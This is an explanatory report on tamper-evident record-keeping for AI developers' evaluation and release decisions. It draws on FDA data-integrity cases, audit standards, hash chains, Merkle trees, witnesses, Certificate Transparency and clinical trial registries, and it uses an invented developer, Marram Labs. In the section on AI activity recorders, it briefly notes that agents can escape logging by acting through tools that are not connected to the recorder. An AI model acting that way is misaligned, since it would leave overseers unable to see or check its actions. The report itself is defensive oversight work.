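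For a model release, this would mean having someone outside the evaluation team search the trail for repeated runs, deleted results and late changes to scores before the approver signs. It also helps to review many decisions together from time to time. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes in Pharmaceutical Online a drug company whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems. The quality team approved each rating, and each one looked reasonable. Reviewers didn't notice that one site never received a high rating until they compared several months of ratings by site. The model had not been trained on data from that site, and some of the site's problems should have been rated high.

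### What inspectors have found

The FDA describes serious violations in public warning letters, which show what people do with weakly controlled records. The letters are a selection of bad cases, so they don't show how common the problems are.

One such letter appears in Ofni Systems' *Warning letter no audit trail function was enabled*. The laboratory used chromatography, which separates a sample into its components to measure them. Its analysts could save methods and results in a folder named "Test" and delete them. The inspector found that files originally stored in the folder were gone. Nobody had enabled an audit trail for it, so the firm couldn't establish which samples the analysts had run, who had run them, or when the files had disappeared. It also couldn't show whether the deleted results were unfavourable or came from harmless practice runs.

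This is the pharmaceutical equivalent of an AI evaluator's scratch directory. A rule that every test run needs an entry has to cover runs in that directory too, including those that staff call trials.

Shared logins are another recurring problem. RAPS's *FDA cites firms for CGMP violations, failure to submit PMA application* reported that Ava Inc. used one username and password for its impurity-testing equipment and that its analysts could modify and delete data. In *Ava Inc* (2026), FDA told the firm to identify everyone with administrator privileges and to explain how it would separate them from laboratory staff, prevent deletion, preserve original data and review its audit trails. FDA had made similar demands of the French manufacturer Fareva Amboise four days earlier, according to *FDA Warning Letter Due to Inadequate Controls over Data Deletion*.

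At another company, all laboratory staff shared an account that could change and delete files, and inspectors found relevant files in the computer's recycle bin. *Data Integrity Problems as Main Topic of an FDA Warning Letter* adds that managers had released a batch without reviewing the testing software's audit trail, a failing inspectors had already noted in 2017. The company promised to end the shared login and give administrator rights only to IT staff outside the quality unit.

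A working audit trail doesn't necessarily deter people from altering records. At the Czech company Interpharm Praha, laboratory staff had full access to the software that processed their chromatography data. They deleted data, added and removed samples, and manually adjusted how the software measured the peaks it uses to calculate results. *Comprehensive Data Manipulation* reports that more than 5,000 of the roughly 9,000 entries in the audit trail recorded actions of this kind. Anyone who had sorted the entries by type would have seen them. In another case, quoted by Ofni Systems, FDA's investigators noticed at least six deleted tests in the audit trails of two instruments. When the firm looked further, it found 25. FDA cited rule 211.68(b), not Part 11.

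An audit trail can be deleted along with the data it tracks, as happened in a clinical trial run by Applied Therapeutics. On 25 March 2024, FDA gave notice that it would inspect one of the trial's sites. Two days later, a vendor working for the company deleted electronic data for all 47 participants, including the audit trails, according to FDA's *Applied Therapeutics, Inc* (2024). The deleted data included assessments used to measure whether the drug worked. After FDA's findings, which also covered other problems, the agency declined to approve the drug in its current form and issued a warning letter, and shareholders sued, according to Cooley's *Beware of BIMO* (2025).

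Whatever the vendor's reason, the timing made the deletion look very bad, and the company no longer had the data to answer the suspicion. AI developers also rely on outside evaluators and cloud services. Their contracts with these providers should forbid deletion without written permission, and developers should keep their own copies of the results and the audit trail.

### Unalterable storage and closed files

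Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission governs how brokers and dealers preserve their business records. For years it allowed electronic storage only in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, often called WORM, for "write once, read many". In October 2022 the commission added an alternative that lets firms use an ordinary system if they keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every modification and deletion, identify the person responsible where applicable, and can recreate the original record.

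Unalterable storage is easier to trust, because a reviewer has to check the storage settings rather than the behaviour of every user. But it protects a record only once the company has stored it. It is also awkward for records that change often, since each correction becomes another file and readers have to work out which one is current. An audit trail fits everyday work better, although it relies on software and administrators to capture every change. A developer could use both, keeping an audit trail while staff draft an entry and moving the entry to unalterable storage once the approver has signed it.

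AS 1215 is the audit documentation standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. An audit firm must assemble its final file within 14 days of issuing its report, down from 45 days before a 2024 amendment. After that, the firm may not delete or discard anything. It may add documents, but each addition must show the date it was added, who prepared it and the reason for adding it. The firm must keep the file for seven years.

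The standard also requires auditors to keep information they found that contradicts their final conclusions on significant matters, including records of how they resolved differences of professional judgement. For an AI developer, this would cover objections to a release and test results that weighed against it.

The design suits release decisions well because they have a natural closing date, the day the decision takes effect. Until then, staff can revise a draft while the audit trail records their changes. Afterward, they can only add to the file. A developer doesn't need the accountants' 14 days, and the delay would be harmful if it let people improve their stated reasons after seeing how the public received the model.

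### One correction, done well and badly

Marram Labs is the invented developer whose release decision RD-15 appeared earlier. It released Marram 2 on 17 March 2026, after the model scored 54% on the virology test, below the 60% threshold. Under a waiver, the company did not wait for the outside testers' final report.

The report arrives on 25 March. It points out that the answer key is wrong for 13 questions, all of which Marram 2 had answered correctly. The true score is 121 out of 200, or 60.5%, which is above the threshold.

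| | Done properly | Done badly |
|---|---|---|
| What staff change | They add a new entry, CR-4, with links to RD-15 and test run TR-119 | Somebody overwrites the test result in RD-15 |
| Scores on view | 54% in RD-15; 60.5% in CR-4 | 60.5% in RD-15 |
| Who | Mina Sato, evaluator, as author; Paul Dube, head of evaluations, as reviewer | "evals-admin", a login that six people share |
| When | Error found 25 March 2026, 09:05 UTC; entry made 11:40 UTC | RD-15 still shows 13 March |
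| Reason | Answer key wrong for 13 questions, so the grader marked correct answers as wrong | "Typo" |
| Evidence | Outside testers' final report, both answer keys and the model's saved answers, with a hash for each | None |
| What follows | New threshold finding, TF-13: reached. New decision, RD-16: Karin Holt limits the model to vetted customers from 14:00 UTC | Nothing; the old finding, "not reached", remains |

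The person who overwrote RD-15 may have meant well, since 60.5% is the right score. But the entry now shows a score above the threshold next to an approval signed by Karin Holt, the chief safety officer. A reader in June would wrongly conclude that she knowingly released a model that had failed its test. Sato's objection that the true score could be above 60% also no longer makes sense, because the score shown is already above 60%.

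Most people will read only the edited entry, although an investigator could recover the old value if the log has a working audit trail, and the edit might satisfy Part 11's requirement not to obscure earlier information. Showing the latest value is reasonable for a laboratory result, which has one correct value. But a decision record also has to preserve what people believed when they decided, so its original figures should stay in place even when they are wrong. A developer should therefore follow the accountants' practice and make every correction a separate entry. The software can display "corrected by CR-4" beside RD-15 without changing RD-15's text.

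Sato and Dube are a good pair for this correction because she objected to the release and he recommended it. The proper version is also uncomfortable for the company because it shows that the model was available to all customers for eight days with safeguards meant for a less capable one, and that the waiver let the release go ahead before the report that revealed the mistake. A reviewer needs this information to judge whether the company should grant such waivers in future.

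Minor corrections can follow a simpler version of the same process. If Ada Lunn, the secretary, misspells a name, she can add a one-line correction without a second reviewer. But the company should define "minor" narrowly, excluding changes to scores, dates, thresholds, conditions and the names of approvers.

### What does not carry over to AI developers

The most important missing safeguard is outside inspection, because no regulator routinely goes through an AI developer's test logs. FDA can go to a drug company, read and copy its audit trails, and refuse to approve a drug if it doesn't trust the data. In several of the cases above, the violations continued until an inspector asked to see the files. An AI developer could copy every control in Part 11 and still have an audit trail like Interpharm's that nobody outside the company ever reads.

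Part 11 also depends on predicate rules, built up over decades, that largely determine which records must exist. No comparable body of law covers AI developers' internal decisions, although some AI laws now set retention periods. A company can write its own predicate rule by listing the required entries in its published safety framework. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a missing entry might then become a legal problem as well as an internal one, and a developer may hesitate to take on that liability voluntarily.

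Drug manufacturing in the EU also has a designated professional, the Qualified Person, who certifies each batch before release. European Commission guidance requires the computer system to allow only Qualified Persons to certify a batch and to record who did. AI has no equivalent profession with its own qualifications and legal standing. A chief safety officer who signs a release gets that authority from their employer and can lose it at short notice.

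Reviewers of AI tests have less experience to draw on than chemists do. Chemists know roughly how often an analyst should need to adjust a chromatography result by hand, so thousands of adjustments are an obvious warning. Nobody has established how many discarded runs are normal in a test of whether a model can help with virology. Developers could start by publishing their rates of discarded and repeated runs, which would at least let outsiders compare the rates.

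Part 11 also places considerable trust in the company that runs a closed system and relies on the threat of inspection to keep it honest. An AI developer without regular inspections needs some other outside check on its administrators, such as depositing hashes of its entries with a party it does not control.

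## Making later alteration detectable

Linking the decision records is better than depositing a separate hash of each one with an outside party, because one short value then fixes the content and order of them all. Unconnected hashes give little evidence of the records' order or of which ones are missing.

### Hash chains

In a **hash chain**, software calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

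h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> || entry<sub>i</sub>)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars mean that the entry's data are appended to the previous hash, so each hash depends on every earlier entry. The starting value, h<sub>0</sub>, is usually all zeros.

Suppose Marram Labs, the invented developer from the earlier examples, had these three entries in its log. The shortened hashes are also invented.

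| | Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virology threshold: 60% | 7d20 | c91b |
| 2 | Virology test TR-119: score 54% | 03ae | 5f44 |
| 3 | RD-15: release to all customers | e6b8 | 1a70 |

After the release, the outside testers find that the true score was 60.5%. A manager changes the threshold in the first entry from 60% to 65% so that the release still looks right. Anyone who recalculates the chain now gets c91b for that entry, while the log shows 7d20. If the manager overwrites 7d20 with c91b, the second hash no longer matches, because the software calculated it from 7d20. The manager has to replace all three hashes to make the log consistent again, and the last one changes from e6b8 to 1a70.

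An auditor who saved e6b8 in March can detect this even if she kept none of the entries. Kao (2026) proves in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that two different histories cannot end in the same hash unless someone has found two inputs that produce the same hash. If the final hashes match and nobody has found such a pair, the final entries must match, and so must the hashes before them. The same argument applies to each earlier entry, back to the first. Numbering the entries extends the proof to histories of different lengths, because their final entries would have different numbers.

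The software must also turn an entry into the same data every time. In JSON, a common text format, two programs can write the same fields in a different order, which changes the hash even though nobody has altered the entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids these false alarms with a stricter binary format that fixes the order of fields and how numbers are written.

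### Rebuilding the chain or cutting off its end

A hash chain is weak against anyone who controls the file it is stored in. Computing the hashes requires no secret, so an administrator can change an early entry and recalculate the hashes from that point on. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small Python library that built a chain of 100,000 entries at about 39 microseconds each, so a forger could rebuild the whole chain in roughly four seconds. Nakrani acknowledges this weakness and leaves the remedy, storing the latest hash somewhere outside the system, to future work.

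An administrator can also delete the last few entries, leaving a shorter chain in which every hash is correct. Restoring last week's backup has the same effect, and the administrator can call it a routine repair.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash chain by editing or deleting events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the final event in the log, because no later hash depended on that event. This is a problem for a safety log because people have most reason to remove an entry just after someone has made it.

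### Merkle trees and short proofs

A hash chain is also inconvenient for a reader who is allowed to see only one entry. To check that entry against the latest hash, the reader needs all the later entries, or just their hashes if the designer chained hashes instead of full entries. For an early entry in a log of a million, the hashes alone would take up 32 megabytes.

A **Merkle tree**, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in neighbouring pairs, and continues until only one hash is left, which is the **root**. For four entries, A to D:

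root = H( H(h<sub>A</sub> || h<sub>B</sub>) || H(h<sub>C</sub> || h<sub>D</sub>) )

An **inclusion proof** lets a reader check that an entry is in the log without seeing the other entries. For entry C, the operator supplies h<sub>D</sub> and H(h<sub>A</sub> || h<sub>B</sub>). The reader hashes C, combines the result with h<sub>D</sub>, combines that with H(h<sub>A</sub> || h<sub>B</sub>), and compares the outcome with the root.

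Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A tree with a million entries, or about 2<sup>20</sup>, has 20 levels, so the proof contains 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash, that is 640 bytes.

A **consistency proof** shows that the operator has only added entries to the log since an earlier date. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The old root is the hash of the new tree's left half. The operator supplies the hash of the right half, and the reader combines the two and compares the result with the new root. If someone had changed entry 2, the left half would no longer match the saved root. Other sizes need a few more hashes, but a log of a million entries never needs more than 21.

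### Signed states, timestamps and witnesses

None of this helps if the company keeps the only copy of the root. The operator should therefore regularly sign a statement of the log's size, its root and the time, and send it to people outside the company. Engineers call this **anchoring**.

Truncation is the easiest change to catch this way. If Marram Labs signed a state with 1,204 entries on 13 March and can produce only 1,202 on 1 April, two are missing. An auditor with the March state can ask what happened to them without knowing what they contained.

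The company's own clock sets the time in the signed statement, so exposing backdating also requires a trusted timestamp on each state of the log. If an approval is absent from the state stamped at 9:00 but present in the one stamped at 10:00, someone entered it during that hour, although its text may have existed elsewhere earlier. A timestamp on the approval alone could not show that it was missing from the log at 9:00.

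If the board and the auditor receive different histories, their signed states will have the same number of entries but different roots. Comparing the two states would give them evidence that somebody used the company's key to sign two histories, but they may never think to do so.

A **witness** is an independent party that does this comparison for readers. It stores the last state it saw and countersigns a new one only after checking a consistency proof. Readers reject any state without the countersignature. A witness needs very little storage. It never sees the entries, so a company can use one without disclosing its test results.

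A company that controls its witness could still keep two histories, so using several witnesses is safer. With four witnesses, readers could require countersignatures from three. Any two groups of three share at least two members, so the company would need two dishonest witnesses to get both histories accepted. A rule of two out of three is weaker because one dishonest witness could countersign both histories, while each of the two honest witnesses unknowingly countersigns a different one.

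Staff can also hold evidence. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes software that returns a signed receipt for every record. The holder can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record and its inclusion proof. At Marram Labs, Mina Sato, who objected to the release, could keep a receipt for her objection. If the objection disappeared from the log, she could use the receipt to show that it had been there.

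### What Certificate Transparency has caught and missed

The largest working example of these methods protects websites. A browser verifies that it has reached the right site by checking a certificate signed by a certificate authority, a company that confirms who controls a site. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and created a false certificate for Google's sites, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Google had no routine way to find out that the certificate existed.

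Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which they published as an internet standard in 2013. Authorities submit certificates to **transparency logs**, which are public, append-only logs designed so that others can detect when an operator removes or rewrites entries. The operator returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, normally 24 hours. Site owners and monitoring services search the logs for certificates that nobody requested, and others check that entries are only added, never changed or removed. Since 2018, Chrome has required logging for new publicly trusted certificates, which gives authorities a strong reason to take part.

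In September 2015, Google discovered from the logs that the certificate authority Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec said its staff had made the certificate for testing and reported 23 such cases. Google found several more within minutes by searching the logs. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, as well as 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Without the logs, outsiders would have had little reason to doubt the first count.

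But a public entry helps only if someone reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses for a public service, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the logs the whole time, but Cloudflare, which runs its own monitoring service for such certificates, didn't notice them until September 2025.

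The checks on the log operators also have gaps. A browser usually accepts an operator's signed promise to log a certificate without checking that the certificate was added. The designers expected browsers and other readers to exchange the log states they had seen, but this never became common. Chrome mostly relies on requiring promises from more than one operator, which makes cheating harder but does not replace exchanging log states.

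An accidental error can also make a log unusable. In 2021, a single flipped bit, probably caused by a hardware fault, put a wrong hash into Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. DigiCert had already signed the resulting root, so it could not repair the tree without contradicting its own signature, and the log had to close. An honest repair would look exactly like tampering, so an AI developer should decide in advance how to close a damaged log and start a new one publicly.

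A website owner can recognise a false certificate because they know which ones they ordered, but hardly anyone outside an AI developer knows which tests it ran. The employees named in a safety entry are best able to spot whether it is false, so they should receive a notice whenever an entry uses their name or key.

### Choosing where to anchor

An AI developer can let outsiders check its history in several ways. These differ mainly in whom outsiders have to trust and how much the company discloses.

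| Option | What an outsider can establish | Cost | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public log | The order and content of all published entries, and whether the operator rewrote them | Servers, staff and outside monitors | Every entry, unless the company publishes only hashes |
| Private log with periodic outside anchoring | Whether entries shown later match the log as it stood at each anchor | Low; one timestamp or set of countersignatures per interval | Root, time and usually the number of entries |
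| Blockchain anchor | The same, without relying on a chosen witness | From a fraction of a cent to several dollars per anchor | Root and time, to everyone and permanently |
| Ordinary Git history | Which saved version followed which, but reliable dates only with outside copies | Almost nothing | Everything, to anyone with a copy of the repository |

**Git** is usually weaker in practice than this table suggests. Each saved version, or commit, contains the hash of the one before it, so the history is a kind of hash chain. But an administrator can rewrite that history, and the dates come from the user's own computer. Many repositories also still use SHA-1, an old hash function. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Git becomes much more useful if an outsider automatically downloads a copy every day and never overwrites earlier ones.

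The case for a **blockchain**, a ledger that many computers maintain together, is strongest when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared five ways of anchoring and concluded that only a public blockchain removes the need for such an agreement. They published roots on a test network and estimated that one anchor would cost about $6.90 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and about a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network that settles its transactions through Ethereum. Anchoring daily would cost around $2,500 a year on Ethereum and less than $1 a year on the cheaper network, though these fees change constantly.

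Readers still need to know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the company. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could anchor two histories from two accounts and later mention only the one that suits it. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' scheme, each operator publishes its account beforehand, for example in a signed statement. An AI developer could publish its account in its safety framework. The blockchain also stores only the root, so if the company loses the entries, the anchor proves that a log existed but not what it contained.

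For most developers, a private log with several witnesses is the best choice, perhaps with a daily blockchain anchor as a backup. A fully public log would expose confidential results, including details of how a model helps with weapons.

Even when a company publishes only root hashes, their timing can reveal information. If Marram Labs anchored its log after each new entry, competitors might infer from a burst of anchors that a release was near. Anchoring on a fixed schedule, even when nothing has changed, avoids this. Inclusion proofs can also reveal information, because they contain the hash of a neighbouring entry. Beshane warns that hashing does not hide a value that people can guess. If the neighbouring entry could contain only "threshold reached" or "threshold not reached", a reader could hash both and see which matched. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents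 this.

### The time between anchors

An insider can rewrite any entry that the company has not yet anchored. If Marram Labs anchored its log every Wednesday, anyone with enough access could change release decision RD-15, entered on Friday 13 March 2026, until 18 March. The model came out on 17 March, so they could still change the entry after the release.

Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated this window for a log that receives one event a second. Anchoring every 1,000 events leaves a window of about 17 minutes and would cost $689 for 100,000 events on Ethereum. Anchoring every ten events cuts the window to ten seconds but would raise the cost to $68,850. On the cheaper network, anchoring every ten events would cost about $23.

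A log of management decisions may get only a few entries a day, so a developer can anchor it every hour. The developer should also block each model release until the witnesses have countersigned an anchored log state that includes the release decision. Then nobody can rewrite that decision unnoticed once the model is public, however often the log is anchored.

The operator might also delay an anchor to gain time to alter the record. Witnesses should therefore know the schedule and report a missed anchor to the board or the auditor. The company should then have to explain the missed anchor, even though the cause is usually an outage.

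### Three systems for recording AI activity

Developers of logging software built three systems in 2026 that apply these methods to AI. Their speeds were measured on different machines and with different workloads, so the figures give a rough idea of the overhead but don't show which system is fastest.

| | AuditWeave (July) | RuntimeGuard-AI V2 (August) | Agent Flight Recorder (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
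| What it records | Sources, data processing, model outputs and the conclusions drawn from them | Automated decisions about whether a request meets a policy | Actions of AI agents, with the checks and approvals before them |
| Time per entry | 22 microseconds | 142 microseconds, or 16 milliseconds if the software waits for the disk | 48 microseconds |
| Larger jobs | Checks 100,000 entries in 1.21 seconds | Builds and signs a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds | Takes up to about 30 milliseconds to close a batch of 100 events and sign its anchor |
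| Tampering tests | Detected all 2,000 alterations | Tests of specific faults, with no overall detection rate | Detected all edits, deletions, reorderings and forks in the full version |
| Outside anchor | None | None | Public blockchain |

AuditWeave detected every change when Nakrani's test program edited, moved, deleted or inserted entries, but a competent insider would also rebuild the chain, which the program did not do. The Agent Flight Recorder results include a harder test, in which a second recorder wrote a different but internally correct history. No version of the system detected this until the researchers compared the history with anchored roots.

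The added delay is small in every case. The summary of the Agent Flight Recorder paper puts it at 48 microseconds per event, but the measurements show that 48 is the total logging time. A plain log took 20 microseconds, so the extra protection added about 27. Most of the work used artificial data, although the researchers also replayed 38 events from a real coding agent and found a similar pattern.

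Beshane's paper is mainly about a different danger, the loss of records in a crash. Software can approve a request at once and save the record a moment later, but if the computer fails in between, the action has happened and the record is lost. Waiting until the disk confirms the record prevents this, but it cut throughput from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. Each of Beshane's receipts therefore states whether the record had reached the disk when the software issued it. The choice is difficult for a busy chatbot, but a decision log should always wait, because nobody approving a model release will notice a delay of 16 milliseconds.

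All three systems record what software or agents do, and none was built to record how managers decide. AuditWeave has an entry type for a person's sign-off, and Agent Flight Recorder stores who approved an agent's action and what that person saw on the screen. Neither would capture a chief executive overruling the safety team in a meeting. Agents can also avoid being recorded if they act through a tool that isn't connected to the recorder, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge. The systems are best suited to producing evidence that a decision record can link to, such as the full record of a test run.

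### Stolen keys

Someone who steals an approver's private key can sign approvals in that person's name, and someone who steals the log's key can sign false log states. The signatures will be valid in both cases, so the company has to rely on other evidence to tell real entries from forged ones.

In May 2020, attackers used a flaw in server management software to break into one of DigiCert's Certificate Transparency logs. DigiCert could not rule out that they had reached the signing key, so it retired the log and treated anything signed after the break-in as suspect. Copies of the log's state that other people saved before the break-in are much better evidence than the dates inside signatures, because a thief with the key can forge the dates but can't change those copies.

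If someone steals Marram Labs' log key, the witnesses' countersignatures still protect the entries up to the last state they signed before the theft. The company should announce the theft, have the witnesses record the last good state, and continue under a new key. Someone then has to check each entry made between the theft and its discovery against emails, computing records and the memories of the people named in it.

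Keeping keys in hardware that signs without revealing them makes theft harder, but it doesn't stop an intruder or a manager from using the hardware to sign something false. Important approvals should therefore need two people with separate keys. Readers must also get the public keys from somewhere other than the log. Beshane's software never accepts a key just because it comes with the signature, since a forger could supply a matching key and signature.

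### Records that outlast their signatures

A court or regulator may examine a release decision ten or twenty years later. By then, advances in computing or mathematics may have broken the scheme used to sign it, and anyone could forge a convincing approval dated 2026. This problem became more urgent in the past week.

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, and to look for several older methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone has broken those methods.

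The list matters for tamper-evident logs because it covers Ed25519 and P-256, two of the most common signature schemes, which both rely on 256-bit elliptic curves. Beshane's receipts use Ed25519. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, since the NSA still accepts a larger curve and RSA, an older scheme, as stopgaps. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already preferred those alternatives and the list might therefore look the same without any new attack.

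The next day's news gave Valsorda's reading some support. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Hurst (2026) calculated in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about one in four unexpired web certificates depends on such a key. Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that Chrome will still accept authorities with 2,048-bit RSA keys, which experts had rated weaker than P-256. That suggests a problem specific to P-256, but Garrett stresses that nobody outside knows how expensive an attack would be.

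Blockchain anchors may be affected too. Garrett thinks it is reasonable to worry about the curve that Bitcoin uses if the weakness extends beyond P-256. Ethereum accounts also sign with that curve, so a forger might be able to publish anchors in a company's name. The computers that maintain Ethereum sign with pairing-based cryptography, which is also on the NSA's list. Old anchors would still exist in thousands of copies, but their protection would depend more on those copies and less on the signatures.

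None of these statements reports a weakness in the hash function SHA-256. In March, Regenscheid (2026) presented NIST's plans to phase out RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, while methods such as strong hash functions stay approved. A hash chain or Merkle tree built in 2026 should therefore still be sound when the signatures on it no longer prove anything.

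The remedy is to **renew the timestamp** while the old signatures are still trustworthy. For RD-15, Marram Labs would take these steps:

1. Collect the entry, Karin Holt's signature, the original timestamp, and the certificates needed to check them.
2. Confirm that everything still verifies.
3. Hash the whole package and have a timestamping service stamp the hash using a newer signature scheme.
4. Keep the package and the new stamp together, and repeat the process before the newer scheme becomes weak.

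A reader in 2045 would check the stamps from newest to oldest. They would show that Holt's signature already existed in December 2026, when, as far as anyone knew, forging one was not yet practical. If the hash function is weakening, the company must also hash the original files again with a stronger one, because a new stamp on an old, breakable hash would not protect the files. Renewal takes little work, since one stamp on a Merkle root can cover a million entries.

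Renewal works only if it happens before forgery is possible. A timestamp added in 2030 to an approval from 2026 shows only that the approval existed in 2030, and someone might have forged it in 2029. The uncertainty about 256-bit curves is therefore a reason to renew records signed with them now. If a company renews too late, saved copies of old log states can still help, because an auditor who stored a log's root in March 2026 can testify to it without relying on any signature.

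ML-DSA, the NSA's preferred post-quantum signature scheme, is the obvious choice for the new stamps. It belongs to a family called structured lattices, and Anthropic published a theoretical attack on that family in late November. Anthropic said that the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in the family. NIST (2026) assessed the work and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. A cautious developer could obtain a second stamp using SLH-DSA, a standard scheme that relies only on hash functions. Both schemes produce signatures of several thousand bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, so it makes sense to sign roots and important approvals rather than every routine event.

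A new log should be ready for further changes of this kind. NIST (2025) calls the ability to replace cryptographic methods without interrupting operations **crypto agility**. For a decision log, each entry should record which hash function and signature scheme it uses, and staff should practise a changeover before they need one. Before choosing witnesses and timestamping services, the developer should check that they can switch too.

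## Fixing test plans before the results are known

Hashes and timestamps protect a test result from later changes. The result can still mislead if the company chose the test, the measure or the pass mark after seeing how the model did.

Marram Labs restricted Marram 2 after the model's corrected virology score was 60.5%, just over the 60% threshold. It still had to run a second set of 200 questions by 30 April. Suppose the model scores 116 on that set, or 58%. If Marram Labs averages the two sets, the result is 59.25% and it can lift the restriction. If it uses the higher score, the restriction stays. Either rule is defensible, but if nobody chose one before the second test, managers can pick the one they like, and every log entry would still be genuine and every hash would still match.

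The number of attempts a developer allows can also make the same model look weak or strong. A model that solves a hacking task on 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, an essay critical of developers' test reports, points out that Anthropic had earlier planned to give its model ten attempts per task, and agrees with the company's original reasons. Outsiders can raise this kind of point only if the earlier plan is public.

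### How trial registries expose a changed plan

Medical researchers have the same problem. A clinical trial normally has a **primary outcome**, the main measurement used to judge whether the treatment worked, such as the number of seizures in six months. If researchers measure 20 unrelated things in a trial of a useless drug, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They can then present that one as what they meant to study. **Outcome switching** means reporting a different primary outcome from the planned one. Researchers may drop the planned outcome, add a new one, swap the planned outcome with a secondary one, or change when they measure it.

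To make this visible, researchers enter the trial's design in a public registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, before enrolling the first patient. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of medical research ethics, requires registration, as do many journals and, for some trials, the law. Researchers can update their entry when the plan changes, but the larger registries keep the earlier versions public, much as an audit trail does for the trial's data. Anyone can then compare the registered outcome with the published one. Under CONSORT, the standard reporting guideline for trials, researchers should disclose and explain any change of outcome made after the trial starts.

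Carlisle (2022), in *Analysis of clinical trial registry entry histories*, warns that people often assume a registry entry can't be changed, when the research team can edit it at any time. Someone who checks a paper against the current entry may be using a plan that the team rewrote to match the paper.

### How often the outcomes change

Estimates of outcome switching vary widely. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review from November 2026, cites a median of 31% of trials across 27 studies. But most earlier studies compared each trial's paper with only one version of its registry entry, or did not report which version they used.

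Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, examined all 1,746 registered randomised trials that German university medical centres had completed between 2009 and 2017 and published by 2022. They compared each trial's registry entry at the start of the trial, at its completion, at publication and in its latest version. For a random sample of 292 trials, they also compared the latest entry with the published paper. They counted a change as major if researchers had added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped one with a secondary outcome, and as minor if researchers had changed how or when they measured the outcome.

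| Among the 292 sampled trials | Any change | Major change |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome changed at some point after the start | 55% | 23% |
| Paper differed from the latest registry entry | 41% | 18% |
| Change visible only in the registry's history | 14% | 4% |

Of the 161 trials with a change, two disclosed it in the paper.

The 14% matter most for anyone designing a record, because in those trials the latest entry matches the paper and only the old versions reveal the change. In 8% of the full set of 1,746 trials, the primary outcome in the latest version of the entry differed from the one listed when the results came out. An AI developer that keeps its test plan on an ordinary web page could also change the plan after seeing the results, and nobody would have the old versions unless they had saved them.

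Researchers may have legitimate reasons to change a planned outcome, such as clarifying a vague definition or finding that a measurement doesn't work. Changes are more suspicious when they tend to favour statistically significant results. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a 2024 study of trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals, examined 56 trials whose published outcome differed from the registered one. In 32 of them, the difference favoured a statistically significant result. Calling a change "minor" can also be misleading, since moving a measurement from 24 to 48 hours may decide whether a drug seems to work.

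### Software finds the changes, people judge them

Checking a registry's history used to be slow because ClinicalTrials.gov's automated interface supplied only the latest version of each entry, so researchers had to open older versions by hand. Carlisle wrote cthist, a free package for the statistical language R that automates this. Given a list of trial numbers, it finds the date of every update, downloads each version, and writes it as a spreadsheet row with the trial's status, size, dates and outcomes. It works with ClinicalTrials.gov and the German registry, and Holst and colleagues used it for their study.

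The spreadsheet shows that the text changed but not whether the change matters. If "seizure rate" becomes "seizure rate as recorded by family members", the researchers may have spelled out what they always intended, or they may have picked the more favourable of two counts. In the German study, two reviewers classified the changes separately and then discussed their disagreements. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their initial agreement was 0.81 for changes between registry versions but only 0.46 for differences between the registry and the paper, partly because many papers didn't clearly identify their primary outcome. AI developers could avoid much of this difficulty by using the same numbered fields in the test plan and the system card.

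### What registration and peer review achieve

Trials registered before they start tend to be better reported. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, a review from June 2026, covers 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement. Of the 13 registered in advance, 62% defined a single primary outcome, compared with 31% of unregistered trials. But only four of the 13 reported a single primary outcome that matched the one they had registered and never changed. The trials registered in advance were also larger and more often run at several hospitals, so their researchers may simply have been more careful or better funded.

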